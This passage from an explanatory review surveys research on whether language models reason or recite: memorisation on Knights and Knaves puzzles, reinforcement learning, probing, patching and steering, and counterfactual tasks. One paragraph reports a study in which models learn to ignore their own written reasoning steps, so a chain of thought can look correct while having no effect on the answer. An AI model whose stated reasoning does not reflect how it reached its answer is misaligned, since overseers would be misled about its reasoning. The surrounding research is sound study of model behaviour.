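| Random guessing | 25 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 42 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 57 | 32 | 11 |

They are now of historical interest. The final version of the paper already reports that o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

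GPT-4o mini's mistakes were mostly not random slips. When Xie and colleagues asked it each three-person puzzle 40 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 42% to 43%. If the model usually reached the right answer and occasionally slipped, taking the most common answer should have corrected many of the mistakes.

The researchers then trained separate versions of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini for each number of people in a puzzle, usually on 1,000 puzzles. They trained some versions on only the puzzles and their answers, and others also on worked solutions written by a program.

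GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of the three-person and five-person puzzles it had trained on. But on the eight-person training puzzles, LiMem reached about 0.5 under some of the changes. Slips alone could produce at most half that score in a model equally good at the original and changed puzzles, so the models must have been relying partly on memory.

Changing a claim hurt performance more than changing the names or the order. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models could understand the same puzzle in different words. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the models solved the puzzle again. A model could recognise the puzzle under new names and give the answer it remembered, which would still be correct.

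Swapping the labels had the largest effect. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's LiMem was around 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definitions because people think of knights as good. If so, this is a kind of content effect, but the training may have strengthened it, since knights had told the truth in every training puzzle. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes a similar problem in other games and attributes it to training on instructions that never vary, which models keep following when the instructions change. In one card game, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10 during training.

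### Unseen and harder puzzles

Training raised the models' scores on unseen puzzles, even when they saw no worked solutions. This would not have happened if they had only memorised answers. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually also helped with puzzles that had fewer or more people.

Among the puzzles they solved, the models were also more consistent on unseen five-person and eight-person puzzles than on training puzzles. This is expected if some of the training answers came from memory, because a model can't have memorised the answer to an unseen puzzle.

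The clearest improvement came from training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, using only questions and answers. GPT-4o mini solved 1% of eight-person puzzles before this training and 52% of unseen ones afterwards. Llama 3 8B, trained the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles, although all its training puzzles had eight people.

Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles. One possible shortcut is to guess that anyone who claims "A is a knight and B is a knight" is a knave, because the claim is true in only one of four possible cases. But weak shortcuts can't easily explain a score of 52% on the eight-person puzzles. If a model identified each person correctly 75% of the time, independently, it would solve only about 10% of these puzzles. To solve 52%, it would need about 92% accuracy per person.

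Some shortcuts are logically valid. For example, Jacob's claim proves that Oliver is a knight, whatever Oliver says. A model that learned to recognise claims of this form would have learned a valid rule, even if it couldn't explain why the rule holds.

Worked solutions generally helped more than answers alone when there were 10,000 training puzzles. But after training on worked solutions to eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini did badly on some puzzles with only two people. In one, it correctly assumed that both were knights and found no contradiction. It then kept repeating that there was no contradiction and never gave an answer, apparently because it had learned how to check claims without learning when to stop.

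### Internal states and wrong answers

To see what Llama 3 8B had learned from answers alone, Xie and colleagues examined its internal states. They gave it puzzles followed by a statement about one person's role, such as "Oliver is a knight". For each puzzle size, half of the 400 statements were true. They then used a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones based on the output of each layer. Before the model was trained on the answers, the classifier's accuracy was usually below 90%. After that training, it was almost perfect around the 14th or 15th layer. Puzzles with more people needed later layers, which suggests that they took more processing.

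The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured it on the same statements they had used to fit the classifier. Each layer outputs 4,096 numbers, so a classifier could separate 400 statements without finding anything meaningful. The comparison with the untrained model is better evidence, since the same method worked less well there. Neither result shows that the model used the information the classifier found to answer.

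Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers. In each puzzle, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them. Llama still improved on unseen puzzles. GPT-4o mini, trained this way on five-person puzzles, did not improve and got worse on easier puzzles. It improved when at most half of the training puzzles had wrong answers.

A simple calculation may explain GPT-4o mini's results. If every number of reversals was equally likely, a wrong answer reversed three of the five roles on average. When every puzzle had a wrong answer, 60% of the individual labels were therefore wrong, and a model that learned from them would tend to learn the opposite of the truth. When only half of the puzzles had wrong answers, 30% of the labels were wrong, so most of the training still favoured the correct roles.

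Llama's improvement is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama learned from the roles that were still correct, but by the same calculation these were always a minority. Learning the answer format may explain some of the improvement, since Llama started at about the level of guessing or below. But a model should learn a format quickly, and the improvement was gradual.

GPT-4o mini also improved after training on faulty worked solutions. Replacing one step with a step from another puzzle slowed its progress. Shuffling the steps did more harm, so their order evidently mattered and the model was not just learning which words appear in solutions.

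### Why memorisation and transfer rose together

LiMem rose while the models got better at new puzzles. Both can happen because LiMem measures only the share of training puzzles for which a model solves the original but not the altered version. As the model fails fewer of the originals, that share can grow along with the share it solves in both versions.

Suppose that early in training a model solves 30 of 100 puzzles, but still solves only 6 of those after they are changed. Its LiMem is 0.24. Later it solves all 100, and 50 of them after they are changed. LiMem has risen to 0.50, but the number of puzzles the model solves in both versions has also risen, from 6 to 50. GPT-4o mini followed this pattern. Its LiMem rose during training, while the share of its correct answers that failed after a change tended to fall.

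Training rewards a correct answer whether it comes from memory or from a general rule, so a model can learn both at once. Xie and colleagues don't know exactly how the general ability develops. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorised wrong answers by building on their reasoning mechanisms rather than overriding them.

But memorising examples doesn't always help a model answer new questions. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way of training models to memorise particular examples more or less strongly. As memorisation increased in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, its accuracy rose on questions it had seen and stayed flat on new ones. Unlike those questions, the Knights and Knaves puzzles share a logical method, so training on one can help a model solve another.

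These results make it hard to sort models into those that reason and those that memorise. A trained model that fails a changed puzzle may have relied on memory for that puzzle and still be able to solve many others. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after a change. For Llama, a classifier using the text of the puzzles or answers reached an AUC of 0.627, and one using the model's internal states reached 0.70. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random puzzle from one group above a random puzzle from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both classifiers were weak predictors, perhaps because some puzzles were labelled as memorised when the model had only made a chance error.

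The final version of the paper reports similar results for zebra puzzles, so the findings don't depend on knights and knaves.

### Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles

Later researchers trained models on these puzzles by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A different team, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These were its scores on test puzzles, in percent:

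| | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 7 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| After training | 99 | 99 | 92 | 80 | 67 |

The eight-person puzzles were larger than any in the training set. The model's scores also rose by 125% on AIME problems and 38% on AMC problems, which come from two American mathematics competitions. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began checking its steps and trying alternatives. At least some of what it learned was therefore not specific to the wording of the puzzles.

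*Logic-RL* also repeated two of the six changes, replacing one claim and reordering the claims. For comparison, it trained the original model on that model's own shortest correct answers. This raised LiMem quickly but test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, with little or no increase in LiMem. The paper concludes that models memorise when trained on examples in the ordinary way and generalise when trained with reinforcement learning.

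The difference in LiMem is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score depends on accuracy. Without any memorisation, a model that solves 30% of the puzzles can score up to 0.21 through slips, while one that solves 90% can score only up to 0.09. The comparison model started with low accuracy, so even a small improvement could have raised its LiMem. It also had poor training material, since the original model rarely solved the larger puzzles.

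The earlier study found that training on examples can lead to large gains on unseen puzzles. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of data also matters. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Models that learned from one correct solution per problem did worse than a model trained by reinforcement learning. Models that learned from about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, did about as well as that model, although many of those solutions had wrong final answers.

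A model can answer an unseen puzzle correctly but reason badly. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) compares rewarding only the final answer with a method that also has the model write steps a program can check. The two methods had similar accuracy on Knights and Knaves, but a GPT model judged the second method's reasoning sound more often. LiMem can't detect this difference because it counts only final answers.

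*Logic-RL* left the names and role labels unchanged, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have helped with the swapped labels. Some newer training puzzles vary the labels. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzle generators for reinforcement learning, includes a version with sages and fools, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses puzzles from that collection with labels such as hero and villain. Training on varied labels should make it harder for a model to link honesty to the word "knight", but it also makes new labels a weaker test of reasoning, since the model may already have practised with them.

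Knights and Knaves puzzles have been public since 2024 and anyone can generate more, so a current model may have trained on thousands of them. A low LiMem score for such a model would be hard to interpret without knowing its training data. Researchers still choose these puzzles partly because they think models are unlikely to have seen them, which is the reason *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives.

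## Evidence from inside the model and from its training text

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and a model can work something out correctly but still give a wrong answer. Researchers therefore also study the calculations that produce the answers and the text the models learned from.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's. The numbers in the last layer determine which token the model predicts next.

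A probe is a classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. Xie, Huang and colleagues used one on knights and knaves puzzles. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it can reveal things that the model's answers don't. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), probes detected some of a model's arithmetic mistakes before it had written the first step. The model's errors came mainly from treating a quantity as needed or ready to calculate when it wasn't. Such an error differs from a random slip in choosing the next word, although the two can look alike in the written answer.

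Activation patching tests whether part of a model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, those activations carried information that affects the answer. In ablation, researchers disable a component and see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they add a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of answer.

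All these methods require access to a model's internals, so most studies use small models that anyone can download.

### Heads that track form

Suppose a model reads "cat lamp cat", then "river shoe river", then "stone bell". The first two examples have the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "stone". If they had been "cat lamp lamp" and "river shoe shoe", the pattern would be ABB and the next word would be "bell". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B problems like these, with words chosen at random so that associations between them could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

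Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that each seem to do one step of the task. In early layers, the first group marks each word's role, A or B, by comparing the word with the others in its example. In middle layers, the second group predicts which role comes next. In later layers, the third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To check that the first group of heads carries roles rather than words, the researchers used pairs such as "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the last word repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Copying these heads' output from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the pattern the output came from. The researchers then disabled the heads with the largest effects one by one, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Disabling heads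 with little effect in the same layers did the same damage only when almost all of them were removed.

This is good evidence that a model can process form separately from particular words. The separation isn't complete, though, because the output of the first two groups still contained traces of the words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain some content effects, but they didn't test that idea. They measured the effects of patching on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about why it fails.

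Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes a syllogism. The prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with letters chosen at random. The model passed if it gave C a higher probability than B, so guessing would succeed half the time.

Early heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then lowers B's score, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence. Kim and colleagues found these heads by replacing the second B with another letter, which broke the link between the premises, and then restoring activations from the original prompt piece by piece. Performance fell when they disabled the whole set of heads, or circuit, and recovered fully when they kept the circuit and disabled all the other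 heads.

The circuit works for any letters and for numbers, so it responds to form, but that doesn't show that it judges validity. In "All A are B. All C are B", the letter B also occurs twice, and suppressing it would again leave C, although it doesn't follow that all A are C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so they can't tell whether the model applies a rule of inference or just avoids the repeated letter. Even on these 15 forms, GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate on only four and did worse than guessing on eight.

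The researchers also replaced the letters with words. The circuit was necessary both when the premises were true ("all humans are mortal") and when they were false ("all people are blond"). But the circuit alone restored the model's performance only when the premises were true. With false premises, other heads evidently also contributed to the answer. Kim and colleagues suspect that these heads carry beliefs about the world.

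Two models can have similar components and still differ in how well they reason. Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns of activity in Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B, but on syllogisms with letters, Llama scored 100% and Pythia 30%. The same kind of task can also produce different components. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a version of the ABA task with one example instead of two. The networks developed heads that mark roles, but not the other two groups of heads that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama, and they applied the pattern to the new words in a different way.

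### Where validity and plausibility overlap

The false premises in Kim's experiment raise the question of how belief influences judgements about logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied this in ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. In one task, the models judged whether an argument was valid, and in another, whether a statement was true.

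The researchers averaged the model's activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the same average for "invalid", which gave a vector pointing from "invalid" to "valid". They made another vector for "true" and "false" in the same way. In the two models they examined most closely, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The validity vector was much less similar to vectors for two other judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, with similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

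The overlap also affected the answers. Adding or subtracting the truth vector in some late layers reversed most of the models' judgements about validity, and doing the same with the validity vector reversed most of their judgements about truth. Models whose truth and validity vectors were more similar tended to show larger content effects. A believable conclusion may therefore push a model towards answering "valid" because the model's representations of truth and validity overlap.

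However, the similarity could partly reflect a general tendency to approve a statement, because "valid" and "true" both express approval and the researchers took the vectors from just before the answer. The comparison tasks don't clearly involve that tendency. Similar vectors are also not enough to produce a large content effect. Across all the models, the vectors were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one, yet writing one reduced the content effect from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5 32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 in Qwen3 14B.

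Bertolazzi and colleagues then subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, and used the difference to steer the models. This cut Qwen2.5 32B's content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The steering mostly changed which arguments the model got wrong, rather than how many. If belief were all that kept the model from applying the logic, removing its influence should have raised accuracy much more. Qwen3 14B's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but 96.7% is also its score with a chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

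### Steering towards an answer

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their vector was the average activation before correct answers minus the average before wrong ones. They tried strengths from −3 to 3, where a negative strength subtracts the vector, and reported the best result for each model. These are the results for four models without solved examples in the prompt:

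| Model | Best strength | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.9 | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.6 | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

Two of the four models did best when Valentino and colleagues subtracted a vector that was supposed to point towards correct answers. They noticed that subtracting the vector generally made the models better at judging valid arguments, while adding it made them better at judging invalid ones. So the vector seems largely to control how readily a model answers "valid". Their measure of the content effect, like SemEval's, also counts a preference for one answer, so correcting that preference would lower the measured effect even if belief influenced the model as much as before.

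No fixed steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers compared the activations for each new argument with stored activations from 2,400 arguments labelled as valid or invalid. If most of the closest matches were valid, they steered the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. The method works much like replacing the model's answer with a probe's prediction. The result shows that the activations contained better information about validity than the model's answers did. But the new arguments had the same logical forms as the stored ones, so the method could have succeeded just by matching familiar forms.

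Steering did not consistently help on other logic tasks, which suggests that it did not improve reasoning in general. On one test that requires chaining several rules, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 53.6% to 56.4%, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%. On a second test, two of the three models got worse and the third stayed the same.

### Placeholder names in causal questions

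In *Vernier* (2026), Yu studied what happens inside a model when a rewording makes it fail. The questions are about causes and effects, and the reworded versions replace nouns with placeholders. One question gives the probability that a husband sets an alarm and the probabilities that it rings if he does and if he doesn't. It then asks whether the alarm is more likely to stay silent than to ring. In the reworded version, the husband becomes X2 and the alarm becomes X3, while the numbers stay the same.

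The largest drops came on CRASS, a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Six models lost between 27 and 40.5 percentage points. Yu concludes that the models probably still have the information they need in their activations but fail to use it. He finds that this explanation fits better than the placeholders removing the information, at least for the models where his method worked.

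In a patching experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, Yu copied the activation at the end of the original question into the same place in the placeholder version, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. The model then gave the same answer as it had to the original on 97% of questions. When the activation came from an unrelated question, the answers matched only 68.5% of the time. The activation at that point therefore helps determine the answer. But because the copied activation came from the original question, the experiment doesn't show that the answer was already present in the placeholder version.

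Yu also trained the models on both versions of 1,500 questions about probabilities, like the one about the alarm. On new questions of this kind, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders. A probe trained to identify a question's subject from the original version also became more accurate on the placeholder version, rising from 48% to 69.5%, so the training didn't work by erasing the subject. However, the probe detects only the subject of a question, not its answer. Before training, the model was only slightly better than guessing at these yes-or-no questions, so it may have learned the method during training instead of gaining access to an answer it already had.

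For CRASS, the placeholders may have removed necessary information. Its questions are about everyday events, so answering them depends on knowing what the words mean. Anyone can say what would have happened if a child had touched a fire, but not if the child had touched X1. The alarm question, in contrast, includes all the numbers needed to answer it. The sizes of the drops fit this explanation. Scores on the alarm-type questions fell by at most 8 points, and in larger samples the drops were not clearly different from zero. On CRASS, Qwen 2.5 7B still did 24.8 points worse with placeholders after the training.

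Yu also tried to correct the placeholder versions by steering. Adding the average difference between the two versions' activations didn't help, and more elaborate corrections often made the model worse. Placeholders apparently don't shift the activations for all questions in a common direction that one adjustment could reverse.

### Training that favours a shortcut

Researchers who train a model from scratch can decide which shortcuts are available to it. Li and Webb did this with the ABA task. In some training sets, any token could be A or B. In others, half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a model could learn each token's role instead of comparing tokens. Models trained on either kind of data were almost always right on new problems of the same kind.

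Their activations differed, though. Li and Webb subtracted the average activation for ABA from a model's activation and added the average for ABB, to see whether the model would switch to the ABB answer. The model switched on 98% of problems when tokens could take either role in training, but on almost none when every token had a fixed role. Varied training data seems to encourage a model to represent a token's role separately from the token itself.

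The behavioural results were less clear. When the researchers reversed the fixed roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as expected if they had learned associations, but models with much larger vocabularies still answered correctly. The 98% must also come from a larger vocabulary, because with 100 tokens the figure was only 5% even without fixed roles. Some models therefore seem to have followed the rule even though the intervention hardly affected them, perhaps because they represented the rule in a way that the intervention missed.

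Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied whether a model uses the steps it writes. They trained small models on two million chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, so 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. A model can compute the last number from the written step, which takes one operation, or it can take the shortcut of skipping that step and computing the number directly from the question, which takes two.

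The researchers made the step unreliable by replacing its first number with a random one in some chains, and they corrupted some questions too. The final answer always matched the original question. If 10% of steps and 1% of questions are corrupted, a model that relies on the step is right about 90% of the time, and one that works directly from the question is right about 99% of the time. Training rewards correct predictions, so it favours skipping the step.

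The researchers tested which method a model had learned by changing the number in the step it had written. When few steps in the training data were corrupted, the answer changed accordingly. Once the share of corrupted steps passed a threshold, the models increasingly ignored the written step. Below the threshold, they kept using the step even where skipping it would have been slightly more accurate, probably because one operation is easier to learn than two.

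A chain of thought can therefore look correct and have no effect on the answer. But a model that skips the step in this experiment still has to multiply and then add or subtract to get the right number, so it has a method, even though its written steps are a poor guide to it.

### "Okay", "chicken" and "wait"

The words a model has already written can also push it towards an answer. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, had models continue sentences such as "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and". After "he learned the theory of", the model was more likely to write "relativity" than after "he studied the principle of". This was still true when the lecturer was Lily instead of Einstein. With names changed like this, the odds of the expected answer in Llama 2 7B were on average about nine times as high with the original wording as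 with the reworded version. The effect arises because "theory of relativity" is a common phrase, so this is a simple case of a model relying on familiar wording instead of evidence. The study used only two small models and apparently very few sentences.

A word can have the opposite effect and start a model reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested Olmo-3-7B before any reinforcement learning. It scored 42% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The researchers then began every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", and let the model continue. Its score rose to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning. Beginning answers with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

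"Okay" also lengthened the average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings made answers twice as long but lowered scores below those with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, "Okay" still scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making this opening more common. It raised the probability of starting with the full stop, line breaks and "Okay" from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions given the same preceding text.

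The effect probably comes from the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". To test whether this mattered, the researchers repeated a shorter version of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout the text. Before this training, the model scored 2.4% when its answer started with "Chicken", and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterward it scored 37.2%, almost the same as its 38.3% with "Okay". "Okay" still worked because the model had learned the association earlier in its training. When the researchers also put "Okay," in front of questions in the training text, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

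"Okay" is a cue that starts reasoning instead of replacing it. It can't have supplied the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the model must already have been able to find many of them but often failed to start reasoning. Rewording a problem might likewise keep the model from using a method it has. The experiment doesn't show that this happened with the Linda or horse problems, because it changed only the beginning of the answer, not the wording of the problems.

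Words later in a chain of thought may matter too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through problems they could solve. The models usually recovered, even from false statements or random characters, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, these phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. The paraphrases were meant to keep the content, so losing these phrases is a plausible cause of the drop. But paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step. Putting "wait" back into the paraphrased text would show how much of the drop came from losing it.

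## Tests that could separate the explanations

Outside researchers can't look inside the strongest commercial models, so they have to rely on the models' answers. A drop in accuracy on reworded problems fits most of the five explanations, but other results can distinguish between them. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone caused the drop.

| Explanation | Flips compared with the noise baseline | Direction of flips | Typical wrong answer | Effect of familiarity | Effect of more reasoning | Effect of clearer wording |
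|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on cues | More | Mostly right to wrong | The familiar problem's answer, or a guess | Helps if the old answer is still right, hurts if it isn't | Small | Small |
| Random slips | The same | Even | No pattern, and different on each run | None | Fewer slips on both versions | None |
| The rewording made the problem harder | More | Mostly right to wrong | A mistake in the harder step | None between equally hard problems | Drop shrinks | Small, unless the wording was the hard part |
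| The rewording changed or blurred the meaning | More | Mostly right to wrong | The right answer to another reading | Small | Small, or a stricter reading | Drop disappears |
| Certain words trigger or disturb the reasoning | More | Mostly right to wrong | Varied | Helps if familiar words start the method | Drop shrinks | Small, but a hint helps |

The first two columns can identify random slips but can't separate the other four explanations. The wrong answers and the effect of clearer wording are more useful for that.

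The altered puzzles give the best evidence for reliance on cues, because many wrong solutions repeated the original puzzle's solution and disguising the puzzles helped. Random slips may explain much of the drop on GSM-Symbolic, which was significant for fewer than half of the models that Długosz and colleagues retested. Slips don't explain why, in Liu and colleagues' tests, replacing a question with an equivalent one changed the answer about 20 percentage points more often than asking the same question again. Extra difficulty could explain GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives, which mostly disappeared with high reasoning effort. Unclear meaning is the most likely reason for GPT-4o's large drop on arithmetic problems with irrelevant clauses, because the drop disappeared without the unclear clauses. The effect of "Okay" on Olmo supports the idea that words can trigger reasoning.

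### Checking that the model understood the change

A model may get a changed problem wrong because it failed to interpret the new rule, or because it interpreted the rule correctly but failed to apply it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. To separate the two explanations, they added a comprehension check that asked a much simpler question about each new rule.

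One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100. For the comprehension check, the model only had to give the next number, such as 20 after 18.

These are some of GPT-4's scores from 2023, in percent, when it had to think step by step:

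| Task | New rule | Usual rule | New rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Locating three objects | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| The card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must show the same number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
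| Logic problems | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 had evidently got most of the new rules right. If it had handled each column of a base-9 sum as reliably as it answered the check, it would have got about 81% of the sums right (0.9 × 0.9), not 38.6%. In chess, it always identified the pieces' starting positions correctly, but its judgments of the openings were little better than chance. The version of Claude tested at the time passed the base-9 check only 47.5% of the time, so its score of 0.9% on the sums is much weaker evidence about whether it could add.

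A comprehension check doesn't rule out that the changed task is harder, because counting in base 9 is easier than adding in it. Wu and colleagues tried to choose equally hard rules but accept that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. In their comparison of bases, GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but rarer, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10.

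After 16 solved examples, GPT-4's score on base-9 sums also rose by 50 points to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The rise is hard to explain if the model could only recite ordinary sums, though Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also expect that people would cope with the new rules given enough time, but they didn't test anyone.

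More recent experiments have found similar failures. One problem in *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) uses Boolean algebra, where AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The problem redefines AB as A + B, and the task is to simplify AB + A′B. Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. A GPT model and a Gemini model both answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning.

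That looks like a familiar answer overriding a new rule, but the definition is also a valid equation in ordinary Boolean algebra. Someone who read it as a fact about A and B, rather than as a new meaning for AB, would correctly answer B. The words "custom operator" make this reading less likely. A comprehension check could settle this by asking what AB equals when A is true and B is false.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer models on 214 matched pairs of questions about football. One version of each question came with tables of real facts about players, clubs and countries. In the other, the researchers changed some of the facts, such as a country's capital or a club's stadium. The correct answer always followed from the table.

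The easiest questions asked the model to read a fact from one row, much like a comprehension check. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on these with real and changed facts. Changed facts lowered its score by 10.1 percentage points on questions that required linking several tables, and by 18.9 points on questions that also involved comparing, counting or ordering records. The model could read the changed facts but used them less reliably in longer problems.

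Wang and Liu also read the explanations and found that models often justified wrong answers with real-world knowledge, which suggests that the errors came from recall rather than random slips. But recall can also raise scores on the real tables, because a model that reasons incorrectly may still remember the right answer. Some of the 18.9-point gap may therefore come from losing that help rather than from being misled by the changed facts. The researchers didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have reduced the gap.

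### Measuring familiarity

Most experiments sort wording into familiar and unfamiliar. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead treated familiarity as a matter of degree. The researchers expected a model trained to predict internet text to do better on common tasks and common answers, even when a fixed procedure always gives the right answer.

They tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

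GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a letter shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the low score, since anyone who can count back one place and three places in the alphabet can count back two. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22. Some wrong answers were fluent sentences unrelated to the message. With a shift of 8, "But this time, there may also be another reason" became "Say what you, think and then be silent".

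The answer's own familiarity mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer given code) ∝ P(code given answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first term on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so how common an answer is doesn't matter. An unreliable decoder is left with several candidates and tends to choose the most common one. A preference for common answers therefore shows that the model's method is unreliable, but not that the model lacks a method.

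Comparing sorting tasks helps rule out difficulty as the explanation. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. In C4, a large collection of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as the reverse. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so working backwards was not in itself the problem. People would probably also be slower at reverse alphabetical order, since they learn the alphabet in one direction, so the gap alone doesn't show that GPT-4 can't sort.

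GPT-4 mostly had to answer without writing out any steps. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, not that models can't do them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks.

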